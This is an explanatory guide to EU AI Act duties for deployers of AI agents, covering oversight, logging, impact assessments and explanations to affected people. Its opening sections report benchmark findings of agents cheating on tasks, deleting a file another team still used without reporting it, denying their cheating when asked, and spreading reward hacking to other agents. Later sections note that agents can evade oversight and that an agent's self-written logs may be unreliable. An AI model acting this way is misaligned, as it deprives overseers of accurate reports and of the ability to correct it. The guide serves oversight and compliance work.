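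In early December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models. It includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

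| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The percentages don't predict how many of the shop's 400 daily assessments will be fraudulent, because the scenarios test for cheating and none of the published examples involves recruitment. Still, the gap between the best and worst models is large enough that a buyer should ask which model an agent runs on and insist on notice before the vendor changes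 it.

The agent's own account of its work is poor evidence that it did the work properly. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. A recruiter who wants to know whether the agent opened an attachment should check a record made by ordinary software rather than ask the agent.

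Workflows with several agents need particular care because cheating can spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem, at 70% compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record.

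In a workflow like the shop's earlier one with four linked agents, the overseer should therefore send back a bad result and also have it removed from any notes or shared files that the other agents can read. The steps for removing it should be in the instructions for use, and if they aren't, the shop should ask the vendor.

### Can people oversee a system meant to run alone?

Gardhouse and colleagues consider Article 14 a poor fit for agents. They argue that it assumes people can follow a system's behaviour as it happens, and can halt the system or reverse what it has done. Agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for that, especially when several of them interact. A shutdown mechanism triggered by certain events works only if someone has anticipated them. Returning to a safe state may be impossible after an irreversible action. Close supervision also removes much of the benefit of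 having an agent that works on its own.

The point about shutdown mechanisms applies to automatic triggers. A recruiter who notices something odd in time can press a stop button even if nobody predicted the problem. Whether an action can be reversed often depends on the system's design. A rejection is hard to take back once the applicant has read it and accepted another job, but if the agent holds its letters for two days, the recruiter can stop it in a safe state before they go out.

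How much time supervision takes depends on the task. If a recruiter spends five minutes on each application without an agent, 400 applications a day take more than 33 hours of work. With the agent and a two-minute review of each application, they take about 13. That still saves 20 hours a day, though much less than a vendor of autonomous agents might promise. If an agent makes thousands of small decisions an hour, review could use up all the time saved.

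Defenders of the Act can point to Article 14(3), which requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Lawmakers thus expected systems to vary in autonomy and did not prescribe one method of oversight for all of them. But a provider can't argue that its agent needs less oversight because it was built to run alone, since Article 14(1) requires every high-risk system to be open to effective oversight. The more the agent does by itself, the more safeguards the provider has to build in, such as delays before irreversible steps, limits on what the agent can reach, and alarms for unusual patterns.

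Some designs will not meet that standard, and the Act keeps them out of high-risk uses. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced, and warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, can produce agents that evade oversight. An agent that rejects applicants within seconds, keeps no readable record and has no way to withdraw its rejection letters would probably fail Article 14, however accurate it was. This restriction seems deliberate, because the article is meant to keep people able to intervene where a system affects health, safety or fundamental rights.

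The critics have a stronger case about information. A vendor that builds its agent on another company's model has to explain the agent's limits to its customers, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act does not require model providers to disclose enough detail for this. The European standard on human oversight is also still a draft, so for now deployers and vendors can consult national guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Before launch, a buyer can also run its own test by planting twenty applications with obvious scoring errors among a normal day's work and counting how many the recruiters catch.

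## From December 2027: keeping logs

A log is a record that software writes automatically as it runs, usually a list of events with their times. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for" such recording throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*), so the provider has to build it in. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep those under its own.

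Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendment left this wording unchanged.

The Act does not specify when the six months begin, but the natural reading is that they run separately for each entry. If the online shop's recruitment agent records something on 9 December 2027, the shop could delete that entry on 9 June 2028 at the earliest. If national law lets rejected applicants sue for discrimination after that date, the appropriate period is probably longer. The provider has to keep its technical documentation for ten years, so in 2030 an authority may be able to read how the provider designed the agent but have no record of how it treated a particular applicant in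 2027.

Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of their documentation under financial services law. A bank that uses a loan agent, for example, can file the logs with its other credit records. Article 26(6) does not specify whether the six-month minimum also applies to these institutions, so they should assume that it does.

### Agents that are not high-risk

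The Act imposes no general logging duty on deployers of agents that are not high-risk. The shop could run its refund agent without keeping logs and still comply with Article 26(6).

Operating without logs would be unwise. The shop has to explain in its accounts why €45 left the company, and a customer may dispute what the agent promised her. If someone breaks into the system, the shop needs to find out what the intruder made the agent do. Under data protection law, the shop must also be able to show that it handles customers' data properly. Logs can also reveal that a manager has begun using a general office assistant for something on the Annex III list, such as comparing employees for promotion.

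### A sample log

Article 12(2), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, sets out purposes for a log, not a list of entries. The system must be able to record events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which it may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system after release
- the deployer's own monitoring

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must show the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

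The following invented log covers one run of the shop's recruitment agent on 9 December 2027. "Yes" in the last column means that one of the three purposes would be hard to achieve without the entry.

| Time | Entry | Does Article 12 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Recruiter 7 starts the run | No, but it helps to prove supervision |
| 09:14:02 | Instruction: score application 4471 against the warehouse job description, version 3, and prepare a letter | Probably, to check that the agent stays within its intended purpose |
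| 09:14:02 | Agent version 5.2, language model version 2027-10, settings version 14 | Yes, to detect a substantial modification |
| 09:14:05 | Tool call: open application 4471. Result: one CV, one forklift licence | Yes, to monitor what the agent does |
| 09:14:06 | Data read: work history, availability, Polish forklift licence | No, but it helps to explain the decision |
| 09:14:09 | Tool call: check the licence in the register. Result: error, country not supported | Yes, because the error may indicate a risk |
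| 09:14:15 | Score: 41 out of 100, with 60 needed for an interview | Yes, to monitor the agent's output |
| 09:14:15 | Points: experience 31 of 40, availability 10 of 20, licence 0 of 40 | No, but it helps to explain the decision |
| 09:14:16 | Rejection letter on hold until 11 December, 09:14 | The letter, yes; the hold helps to prove supervision |
| 10:02:40 | Recruiter 7 opens the CV and the licence | No, but it helps to prove supervision |
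| 10:04:31 | Recruiter 7 reverses the rejection because the licence is valid | The reversal, probably, because it reveals an error; the recruiter's identity and reason help to prove supervision |
| 10:04:50 | Tool call: send invitation. Result: the mail server accepts it | Yes, to monitor the outcome |

A provider could dispute some of these answers, because the Act requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The draft European logging standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, supports including the version numbers and the instruction. It describes traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

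The log would also help the shop find other applicants with the same problem. A search for "country not supported" would bring up everyone whose foreign licence the agent failed to check, even if no recruiter had noticed a pattern.

### Whether a log can prove supervision

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI share high-risk work, logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough to comply, because many failures come from unclear delegation or from how people exercise oversight. This probably reads too much into Article 12, which requires logs to identify human reviewers only for remote biometric identification. But it is good advice for deployers, who will want evidence that their overseers did their work.

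In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) is more cautious about what Article 12 requires. He argues that a log can be used to answer a yes-or-no legal question only if it contains the facts the answer depends on. A list of permitted actions is not enough to establish that a person was able to intervene, because that depends on whether someone had the authority and enough time. The two-day hold in the sample log shows that there was time, but the log would also have to show that recruiter 7 was allowed to reverse rejections that day.

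Janssen plans to test this by giving three expert panels the same cases with increasingly detailed records, but his July 2026 report contains no results. His argument is convincing for a log on its own. But investigators can often fill the gaps from staff rotas and permission settings, so a plain log is more useful in practice than readers might conclude from his argument. The shop should keep the rotas and permission settings for as long as it keeps the log.

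### When several vendors hold the record

Suppose the recruitment agent runs on its vendor's servers, uses another company's language model, checks licences in a public register and books interviews through an outside calendar service. The vendor has the list of steps, the model company may have the text sent to the model, and the register has a record of queries. The shop may see only the score and the letter. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) calls this a structural problem with agents, because no single log captures the complete decision.

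The Act only partly solves this problem. The register and the calendar service are normally neither provider nor deployer of the recruitment agent, so Articles 19 and 26(6) do not bind them. The Act also does not define "under their control". If the shop can export logs from the vendor's dashboard or choose when they expire, it probably controls them and should not let them be deleted after thirty days. If the vendor gives the shop no access to logs, the shop has little to keep under Article 26(6), but it still has to monitor the agent and can hardly do that without records.

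The shop should therefore settle in the purchase contract which logs it can export, how long the vendor keeps the rest, and how quickly the vendor will hand them over after an incident. The vendor can make similar arrangements with its suppliers in the written agreements that Article 25(4) requires.

Someone then has to match the records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists matching audit records across organisations as an open problem. Attaching a shared run number to every tool call helps, and so do accurate clocks. If the mail server's clock were thirty seconds slow, the invitation in the sample log would appear to have gone out at 10:04:20, eleven seconds before the recruiter approved it.

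The messages between agents can matter more than the calls to the language model. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports on consumer finance in the United States, where lenders have to give reasons for refusing credit. To work out which documents had contributed which factors to a decision, the developers had to record what the agents passed to one another. The same method would suit a European shop's four-agent recruitment workflow, although US credit law does not bind the shop. If the log keeps the table that the parsing agent sends to the ranking agent, a recruiter can see which agent got a licence wrong.

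Such a record can also show whether information reached an agent that should not have had it. Janssen describes one agent that reads confidential documents about a deal and another that writes to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted, but a list of actions does not show whether information passed from the first agent to the second. In recruitment, the same question would arise if an applicant asked the scheduling agent for a sign language interpreter and then dropped in the ranking. Janssen acknowledges that information can still become untraceable, for example when an agent summarises what it has read.

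### Shared accounts and self-written approvals

An agent may split its task among other agents, called sub-agents. Suppose one sub-agent checks licences, another writes letters, and both log in to the shop's systems as "recruit-01". If a letter goes to the wrong person, the mail server's log shows only that recruit-01 sent it, not which sub-agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a concept paper in which the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence observes that company audit systems were not designed for agents that delegate to other agents.

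The Act does not expressly prohibit shared accounts, but a provider that cannot tell which component acted will struggle to identify the source of a risk, which is one purpose of the Article 12 log. It is better to give each sub-agent its own identity and record who assigned the task, what the assignment allowed and when it expired. Janssen notes that proving delegated authority requires showing that it was valid when it was used, so a list of current permissions is not enough if they have since changed. Recruiters should not share a login either, because the shop could then not show that a trained person made the decision.

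A log is also less reliable if the agent writes it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents often record their own approvals and that some actions leave no trace outside the agent's log. It recommends comparing that log with a record that the agent does not write. If the mail server sent 93 letters and the agent's log shows 90, the shop needs to account for the other three. Ordinary software, not the agent, should record the recruiter's click. Even then, the record cannot show whether the recruiter thought about the decision.

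According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic and tamper-evident, meaning any later change can be detected. Article 12 requires only automatic recording. Tamper-evidence is still worth having, particularly in a dispute, but it does not correct an entry that was false when it was recorded.

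### Logs and data minimisation

Under Article 2(7) of the Act, as rewritten by the 2026 amendment, EU data protection law applies to personal data that organisations process in connection with their duties under the Act (EUR-Lex). The GDPR allows an organisation to keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. A log that copies every CV is hard to justify under that rule. At 400 applications a day, it would hold 8,000 CVs after four working weeks, all of which the shop already stores in its recruitment database.

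Article 26(6) does not apply if data protection law provides otherwise, but the shop probably still has to keep the required log entries for six months. The GDPR sets no specific period for such logs, and it permits processing that is necessary to comply with a legal duty. Its minimisation principle would instead limit how much personal data the entries contain. However, a data protection authority could interpret "provides otherwise" more broadly.

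If an applicant asks the shop to erase her data after three months, the shop can keep the log entries that the Act requires by relying on the GDPR's exception for legal duties. It would find it much harder to use that exception for an extra copy of her CV that it keeps only for convenience.

The sample log identifies the applicant by number and records that she has a Polish licence, without including a picture of it. The CV can stay in the recruitment database, provided the database keeps it for as long as the log refers to it. If the shop deletes the CV after three months, nobody can check later whether 31 points for experience was fair. Keeping less data can protect the applicant, but it can also hurt her, because she may need the evidence to challenge a rejection.

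The log also contains personal data about staff. It shows that Recruiter 7 had the CV open for 1 minute and 51 seconds, which is useful evidence of supervision but also measures an employee's work. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), in its summary of the draft international standard, lists user IDs among the things to log only "where privacy permits". The shop can use staff codes and restrict who may match them to names. It should not have an AI system rate its recruiters from these figures, since monitoring workers' performance is also a high-risk use.

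### Whether a model's written reasoning is a log

Many language models generate reasoning text before they answer or call a tool. The Act does not mention this text. The draft international standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, defines an AI system's log as recorded information about the system's operation, behaviour, inputs, outputs or context, in structured or unstructured form. That definition is broad enough to include the reasoning text.

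If the agent's software automatically saves the reasoning, the saved reasoning is probably a log, and the shop must keep it for six months if the log is under the shop's control. If the software discards the reasoning, Article 12 probably does not require the provider to save it, because a record of tool calls, errors and outputs will normally serve the article's purposes. This gives a provider some incentive to save less. The model's developer may return only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, and the shop then has nothing more to keep.

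Written reasoning is weak evidence of why the agent reached a decision, because it may not match what determined the score. In the sample run, the model might have written that the applicant had no valid licence, when in fact the register had returned an error. Comparing the reasoning with the register's response would help the vendor find the fault, but someone who read only the reasoning would be misled. The reasoning may also contain guesses about an applicant's health or family, for example to explain a career break. When an applicant asks for an explanation, the points for each criterion are a better starting point.

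### The draft logging standards

Two draft standards deal with logs. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes how to log events in AI systems generally, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that dividing the work this way avoids developing the same technical rules twice.

Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage, and DIN, the German standards body, lists its German version as a project. *naSRPS EN 18229-1* (2026), a page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS, says that the public enquiry on prEN 18229-1 opened on 28 May 2026 and lists 27 July as the closing date. The European versions are listed for publication on 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for ISO/IEC 24970. If these dates hold, vendors will have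 about six months with the finished texts before the Annex III duties start.

The May draft of prEN 18229-1 narrowed its scope to logging. Nannini and colleagues, who worked from the January 2026 drafts, described the standard as also covering transparency and human oversight.

The international draft calls for logging in three situations: normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Its examples include software errors, unusual inputs, signs of bias and gradual changes in a model's performance. It says little about agents, but lists hand-offs of decisions between AI systems as a source of log data. Providers would have to justify which events they log, how accurate their timestamps are and what they leave out for privacy reasons. According to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is in use. This is particularly true of an agent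 that chooses its own steps. The European draft addresses this problem with a section on continually reassessing which events to log.

The European draft also ties the storage period to the possible harm. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must ensure the logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. For a recruitment agent, that could well mean more than six months, because an applicant may learn only much later that the agent rejected everyone with a foreign licence.

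The European draft's definition of an event also covers an expected change that does not happen. A provider could therefore log a lack of supervision, such as when the two-day hold on a rejection letter ends before any recruiter has opened the application.

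## From December 2027: informing affected people and assessing the impact on them

The people an agent assesses normally don't see the logs or supervisors that help an organisation find the agent's mistakes. The Act therefore requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell those people about the system and to explain certain decisions on request. Some deployers must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment, before they start using it.

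Suppose a bank buys an agent for consumer loans of up to €20,000. The agent reads the application and a year of transactions on the applicant's current account, obtains a score from a credit agency, and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer then decides. The vendor first sells the product in January 2028 and the bank starts using it in March, so the exemption for older systems does not apply.

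### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from these deployers:

- bodies governed by public law, and private entities that provide public services, for nearly all Annex III uses
- any organisation that uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score
- any organisation that uses AI to assess risk and set prices for people's life or health insurance

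The bank has to assess its loan agent because of what the agent does. A private bank does not have to do this assessment for a recruitment agent, and neither does the online shop. According to *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a paper by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, fraud detection is excluded. Safety components of critical infrastructure are also excluded, even when a public body runs them.

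The Act does not define "private entities providing public services". Its preamble mentions education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. A private university that selects students with an agent is probably covered, but it is less clear whether a company that sells evening classes is. Public bodies should also check their national law, because *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum and that national authorities may demand more from the public sector.

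### The bank's assessment

The amended Act requires the assessment to have six elements, which RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces. The bank's answers might begin as follows.

| Required element | The loan agent |
|---|---|
| The deployer's processes in which it will use the system | The agent handles online applications for up to €20,000 and recommends an outcome. An officer decides within one working day. |
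| Period and frequency of use | Two years at first, with about 200 applications a day |
| People and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, their families and joint account holders, and in particular self-employed people and recent immigrants |
| Specific risks of harm to them | The agent may mistake irregular income for low income, give newcomers a poor rating because their credit history is short, or infer an illness from pharmacy payments. |
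| Human oversight, according to the instructions for use | Officers see the figures behind each recommendation and can correct them. |
| Measures if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | A named manager can suspend the agent. The bank reopens affected applications and has a complaints desk. |

Article 27 requires the assessment to describe the specific risks to the groups the deployer has identified, so a warning of "possible discrimination" alone would not be enough. The deployer must also take the provider's instructions for use into account.

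To check whether the agent treats an ethnic group worse, the bank may need data on ethnic origin, which data protection law normally restricts. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added in 2026, allows but does not require deployers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias. The bank must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a European network of digital rights groups, lists sensitive data among the areas where the amendment weakened or complicated safeguards.

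The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has done. If the bank later extends the agent to mortgages or gives it web search, it must update the assessment because the process and the risks have changed.

The bank must then notify the market surveillance authority, normally its financial supervisor, of the results. A deployer may be exempt from notifying if the authority has allowed the system onto the market without the usual conformity assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security.

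Article 27 does not require the bank to wait for approval, and it sets no level of risk at which the bank must abandon the project. CECU criticises the assessment as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements. That description is fair, and a careless bank could treat the assessment as mere paperwork. But the assessment leaves a dated record of the risks the bank knew about, which would make it hard for the bank to claim later that nobody had foreseen them.

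### The data protection impact assessment

The bank also needs a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR, which applies to processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, including systematic automated evaluations that lead to significant decisions. Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's information in this assessment. If the provider's instructions state that the agent is less accurate for self-employed applicants, the bank must include that in its assessment.

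The data protection assessment examines whether the bank needs each kind of personal data and how it protects that data. Unlike the Article 27 assessment, it requires the bank to consult the data protection authority before processing the data if a high risk would remain despite the bank's safeguards. It also applies to more deployers. The online shop does not have to do an Article 27 assessment for its recruitment agent, but it almost certainly has to do one under the GDPR.

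### A draft template and a small amendment

The official template for the fundamental rights assessment exists only as a draft. The European Commission announced it on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, with an explanatory notice and a consultation that runs until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also looked for deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and submit it with their notification. The Commission also plans to offer it as an online tool.

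An organisation that wants to start earlier can work through the six elements with *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide divides the work into five phases and mainly addresses public authorities. Using it early should save work later because the draft template follows the structure of the same article, but the deployer will still have to transfer its answers to the official form.

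The 2026 amendment left the six elements and the notification unchanged, but it changed how the bank can use its data protection assessment. Under the original text, the fundamental rights assessment was to "complement" the data protection assessment where the two overlapped. The bank may now refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them in.

EDRi warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, however, welcomes the survival of the assessment, which some companies wanted to abolish, and points out that deployers must still assess the effects on fundamental rights. The wording supports ECNL, because the bank may use a cross-reference only where the other assessment already meets the obligation. For example, the bank could reuse its description of the transaction data, but it would still have to consider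 an applicant's children, who may suffer from a refusal even though the agent never processes their data. Whether banks do this properly will depend partly on how prominent the question is in the final template.

### Public authorities and the EU database

Under Article 26(8), a public authority must check that the provider has registered a high-risk system in the EU database. If the system is missing, the authority may not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. A town council buying an agent to assess housing benefit claims should therefore look up the exact product before signing the contract.

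Article 49 also requires the council to register itself and its use of the system. The entry includes summaries of both impact assessments, so residents can read what the council found. Private banks do not have to register their use, and their customers may never learn what the bank's assessment contained. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

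The assessment duty in Article 27 applies to "bodies governed by public law", while the registration duty in Article 26(8) applies to "public authorities". A savings bank set up under public law may therefore have to assess its recruitment agent's impact on fundamental rights without having to register its use of the agent.

### Telling workers

Before putting a high-risk system into service or using it at the workplace, employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that the workers "will be subject to the use" of the system (Article 26(7), as published on the European Commission's page).

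The clearest case is an agent that assigns warehouse shifts based on each worker's past reliability, where the employer has to inform the staff before the agent produces its first rota. The bank's loan officers are a less obvious case because the loan agent assesses applicants, but the officers would also be affected if the agent's dashboard ranked them by how quickly they work. Job applicants are not yet workers, so they receive notice under a different paragraph.

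Article 26(7) only requires employers to say that the system will be used. A short notice should be enough if it names the system, explains what it assesses, and gives the start date and a contact person. According to the Act's preamble, the duty fills gaps in other laws on informing workers, so a small company without a works council must still tell its staff.

National law may require much more of employers than the AI Act does. Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers, and it also allows more favourable collective agreements. In Germany, for example, a works council generally has to agree before an employer introduces software that can monitor employees. An employer that posts a notice the week before launch could therefore comply with the AI Act but still break German law if the works council hasn't agreed.

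### Telling applicants

Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. The bank must inform every applicant, including those who get their loan, even though the officer makes the final decision. This duty has no exception for cases where the use of AI is obvious, unlike the requirement to tell people they are talking to AI.

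The article doesn't specify when the bank must give the notice. But it refers to people who "are subject to" the system, so the bank should inform them before the agent starts its assessment. The application form is the natural place to do this. The preamble says the notice should also cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. The bank could write: "An AI agent will check your application and recommend whether we should lend to you. A loan officer will then decide. If we refuse, you can ask us to explain the decision and the agent's part in it."

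A greeting that tells the applicant she is talking to an AI chatbot is not enough, because it doesn't tell her that the bank is using AI to assess her credit. The bank also should not rely on a line in its privacy policy, which few applicants will read.

### When the GDPR treats a decision as automated

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a significant decision can be based solely on automated processing only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

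In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder to avoid these rules by having an employee sign off each decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score estimating how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

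If the bank nearly always refuses people below a certain score, the credit agency is therefore making an automated decision under the GDPR. The same reasoning probably applies to the agent's recommendation if the loan officers follow it almost automatically. This is not certain, because the SCHUFA case involved two separate companies, but it would be strange if a bank could avoid the rule by scoring applicants itself.

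The bank should record how often its officers depart from the agent's recommendation and how long they spend on each file. A high rate of agreement alone does not prove that the review is superficial, because the agent may usually be right. But if officers agree in 99% of cases after thirty seconds each, the bank would be wise to treat the decisions as automated.

### A refused applicant asks why

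Suppose a woman applies for €12,000 over four years at 7.5% interest, with repayments of about €290 a month. The agent finds a net income of €2,300 and regular costs of €1,650, which leaves €650. After the repayment she would have €360, but the bank requires at least €400. The agent recommends refusal, the officer agrees, and the applicant asks for the reasons.

The leading judgment on what the bank must tell her concerns an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which carried out the assessment, failed to explain it properly. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case, sets out what the GDPR requires. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it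 used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

| The bank's reply | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| "You do not meet our lending criteria." | No. It gives neither her data nor the agent's role. |
| The scoring formula and the agent's complete log | No. She could not be expected to work out the reasons. |
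| The figures for her income, costs and repayments, and the €400 minimum | Probably under the GDPR, if they fully explain the result, but it omits the agent's role. |
| The same figures, plus what the agent did, what the officer checked, and that costs €40 lower would have met the minimum | Probably, under both laws |

The last reply lets her check the bank's work. She might see that the €1,650 includes €120 a month for a loan from her sister that she has since paid off. Without that payment, she would have €480 left after the repayment on the new loan, well above the minimum. The bank could also tell her that a loan of €10,000, with repayments of about €242, would have left her with €408.

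The figures should come from the log, not from an explanation the agent writes. If the credit agency's score also counted, the bank should say how much and refer her to the agency for an explanation of the score.

The vendor may object that some of this is a trade secret, but the Court does not allow a company to refuse on that ground alone. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The article *Dun & Bradstreet* calls the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions, because the Court excludes in-depth technical information and the balancing procedure is burdensome. This criticism matters little for this applicant, who needs her figures and not the source code. It matters more for someone who suspects that the agent discriminates, because a single explanation won't reveal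 a pattern across thousands of applicants.

### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer (the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* has the current text). The right applies if the deployer based a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the person considers the decision's legal or similarly significant effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. As the law firm Steptoe explains, the right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure.

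The deployer has to act only when someone asks. Article 86 sets no deadline for the reply, whereas the GDPR normally allows one month. The Austrian social affairs ministry notes in its manual for businesses (Sozialministerium, 2025) that the article also gives no detailed instructions on content. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. That is a good practical test, and the Court applies much the same one under the GDPR.

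Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore sees it as secondary to the GDPR. Article 86 may add very little for the loan agent. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, already entitles consumers to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them by automated means.

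Article 86 is more useful when a person really makes the decision. If a recruiter at the online shop reads a CV, considers the agent's ranking and rejects the applicant for reasons of her own, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions do not apply. The applicant can still use Article 86 to find out what part the ranking played. An organisation that prepares one standard reply covering both the person's data and the agent's role won't have to decide each time which law applies.

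It is unclear when the right under Article 86 begins. The 2026 amendment postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in the Sozialministerium's consumer manual before the amendment. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed part. A deployer can therefore argue, probably correctly, that until 2 December 2027 no system counts as high-risk under Annex III and nobody can use the right. The same argument applies to registration under Article 49. The GDPR still applies in the meantime, so refusing to explain automated decisions until December 2027 would be a mistake.

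### Can the bank describe in advance what the agent will do?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not adequately protect "contextual integrity" when agents work across different parts of people's lives. Contextual integrity means that information flows only in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. A customer who pays a fertility clinic, a trade union and a church from her current account has shared those facts with the bank so that it can make the payments. An agent told to look for anything relevant to loan repayment may use all three facts. It may also look up her employer online and rate her lower because of a report about redundancies.

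This is a serious problem for both impact assessments, because the bank writes them before the agent has chosen its steps. Either one might list "transaction data" and "public information" but omit the clinic and the redundancies, the details the applicant would object to.

A bank that cannot describe what its agent will consult should limit the agent's access until it can. The GDPR requires an organisation to specify its purposes when it collects personal data, and Article 27 of the AI Act requires it to describe its processes and the specific risks. A bank cannot honestly do either if its agent has open-ended access. It could have ordinary software sort the transactions into totals for income, housing, debt repayments and other regular costs, and give the agent only those totals. It could also block web search. The language model would then never receive the payment to the clinic as a separate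 item.

This reply is convincing for the loan agent, because assessing a loan requires only a few kinds of data and the bank loses little by withholding the rest. But narrower access does not prevent every unwanted inference. Four months of lower income may reveal parental leave even if the agent sees only totals, so the bank should also test whether applicants with such dips fare worse than others with the same means.

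The assessment can also become outdated. Article 27 requires an update when the deployer "considers" that something has changed, so a bank that never checks has an easy excuse for not updating it. If the bank compared the data sources in the agent's log with those in the assessment each month, it could see whether the agent had begun to use a new one.

The criticism remains strong for general office assistants. They are useful because they combine mail, calendars and files, so limiting them to a few known sources would make them much less useful. Most are not used for any purpose listed in Annex III, so their deployers do not have to carry out an assessment under Article 27. Data protection law still applies, but employees and customers learn very little about what will happen to their information from an assessment with a description as broad as "may read any email for any office task".

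## Who enforces the duties, and the fines

In most cases, market surveillance authorities enforce these duties. These are national bodies that check products against EU rules, and they have to detect and act on breaches such as a bank skipping its impact assessment or an employer continuing to use a faulty recruitment agent. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor systems remotely, demand corrections and impose penalties. They can also demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code.

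Which authority supervises a deployer depends on who the deployer is and what its agent does.

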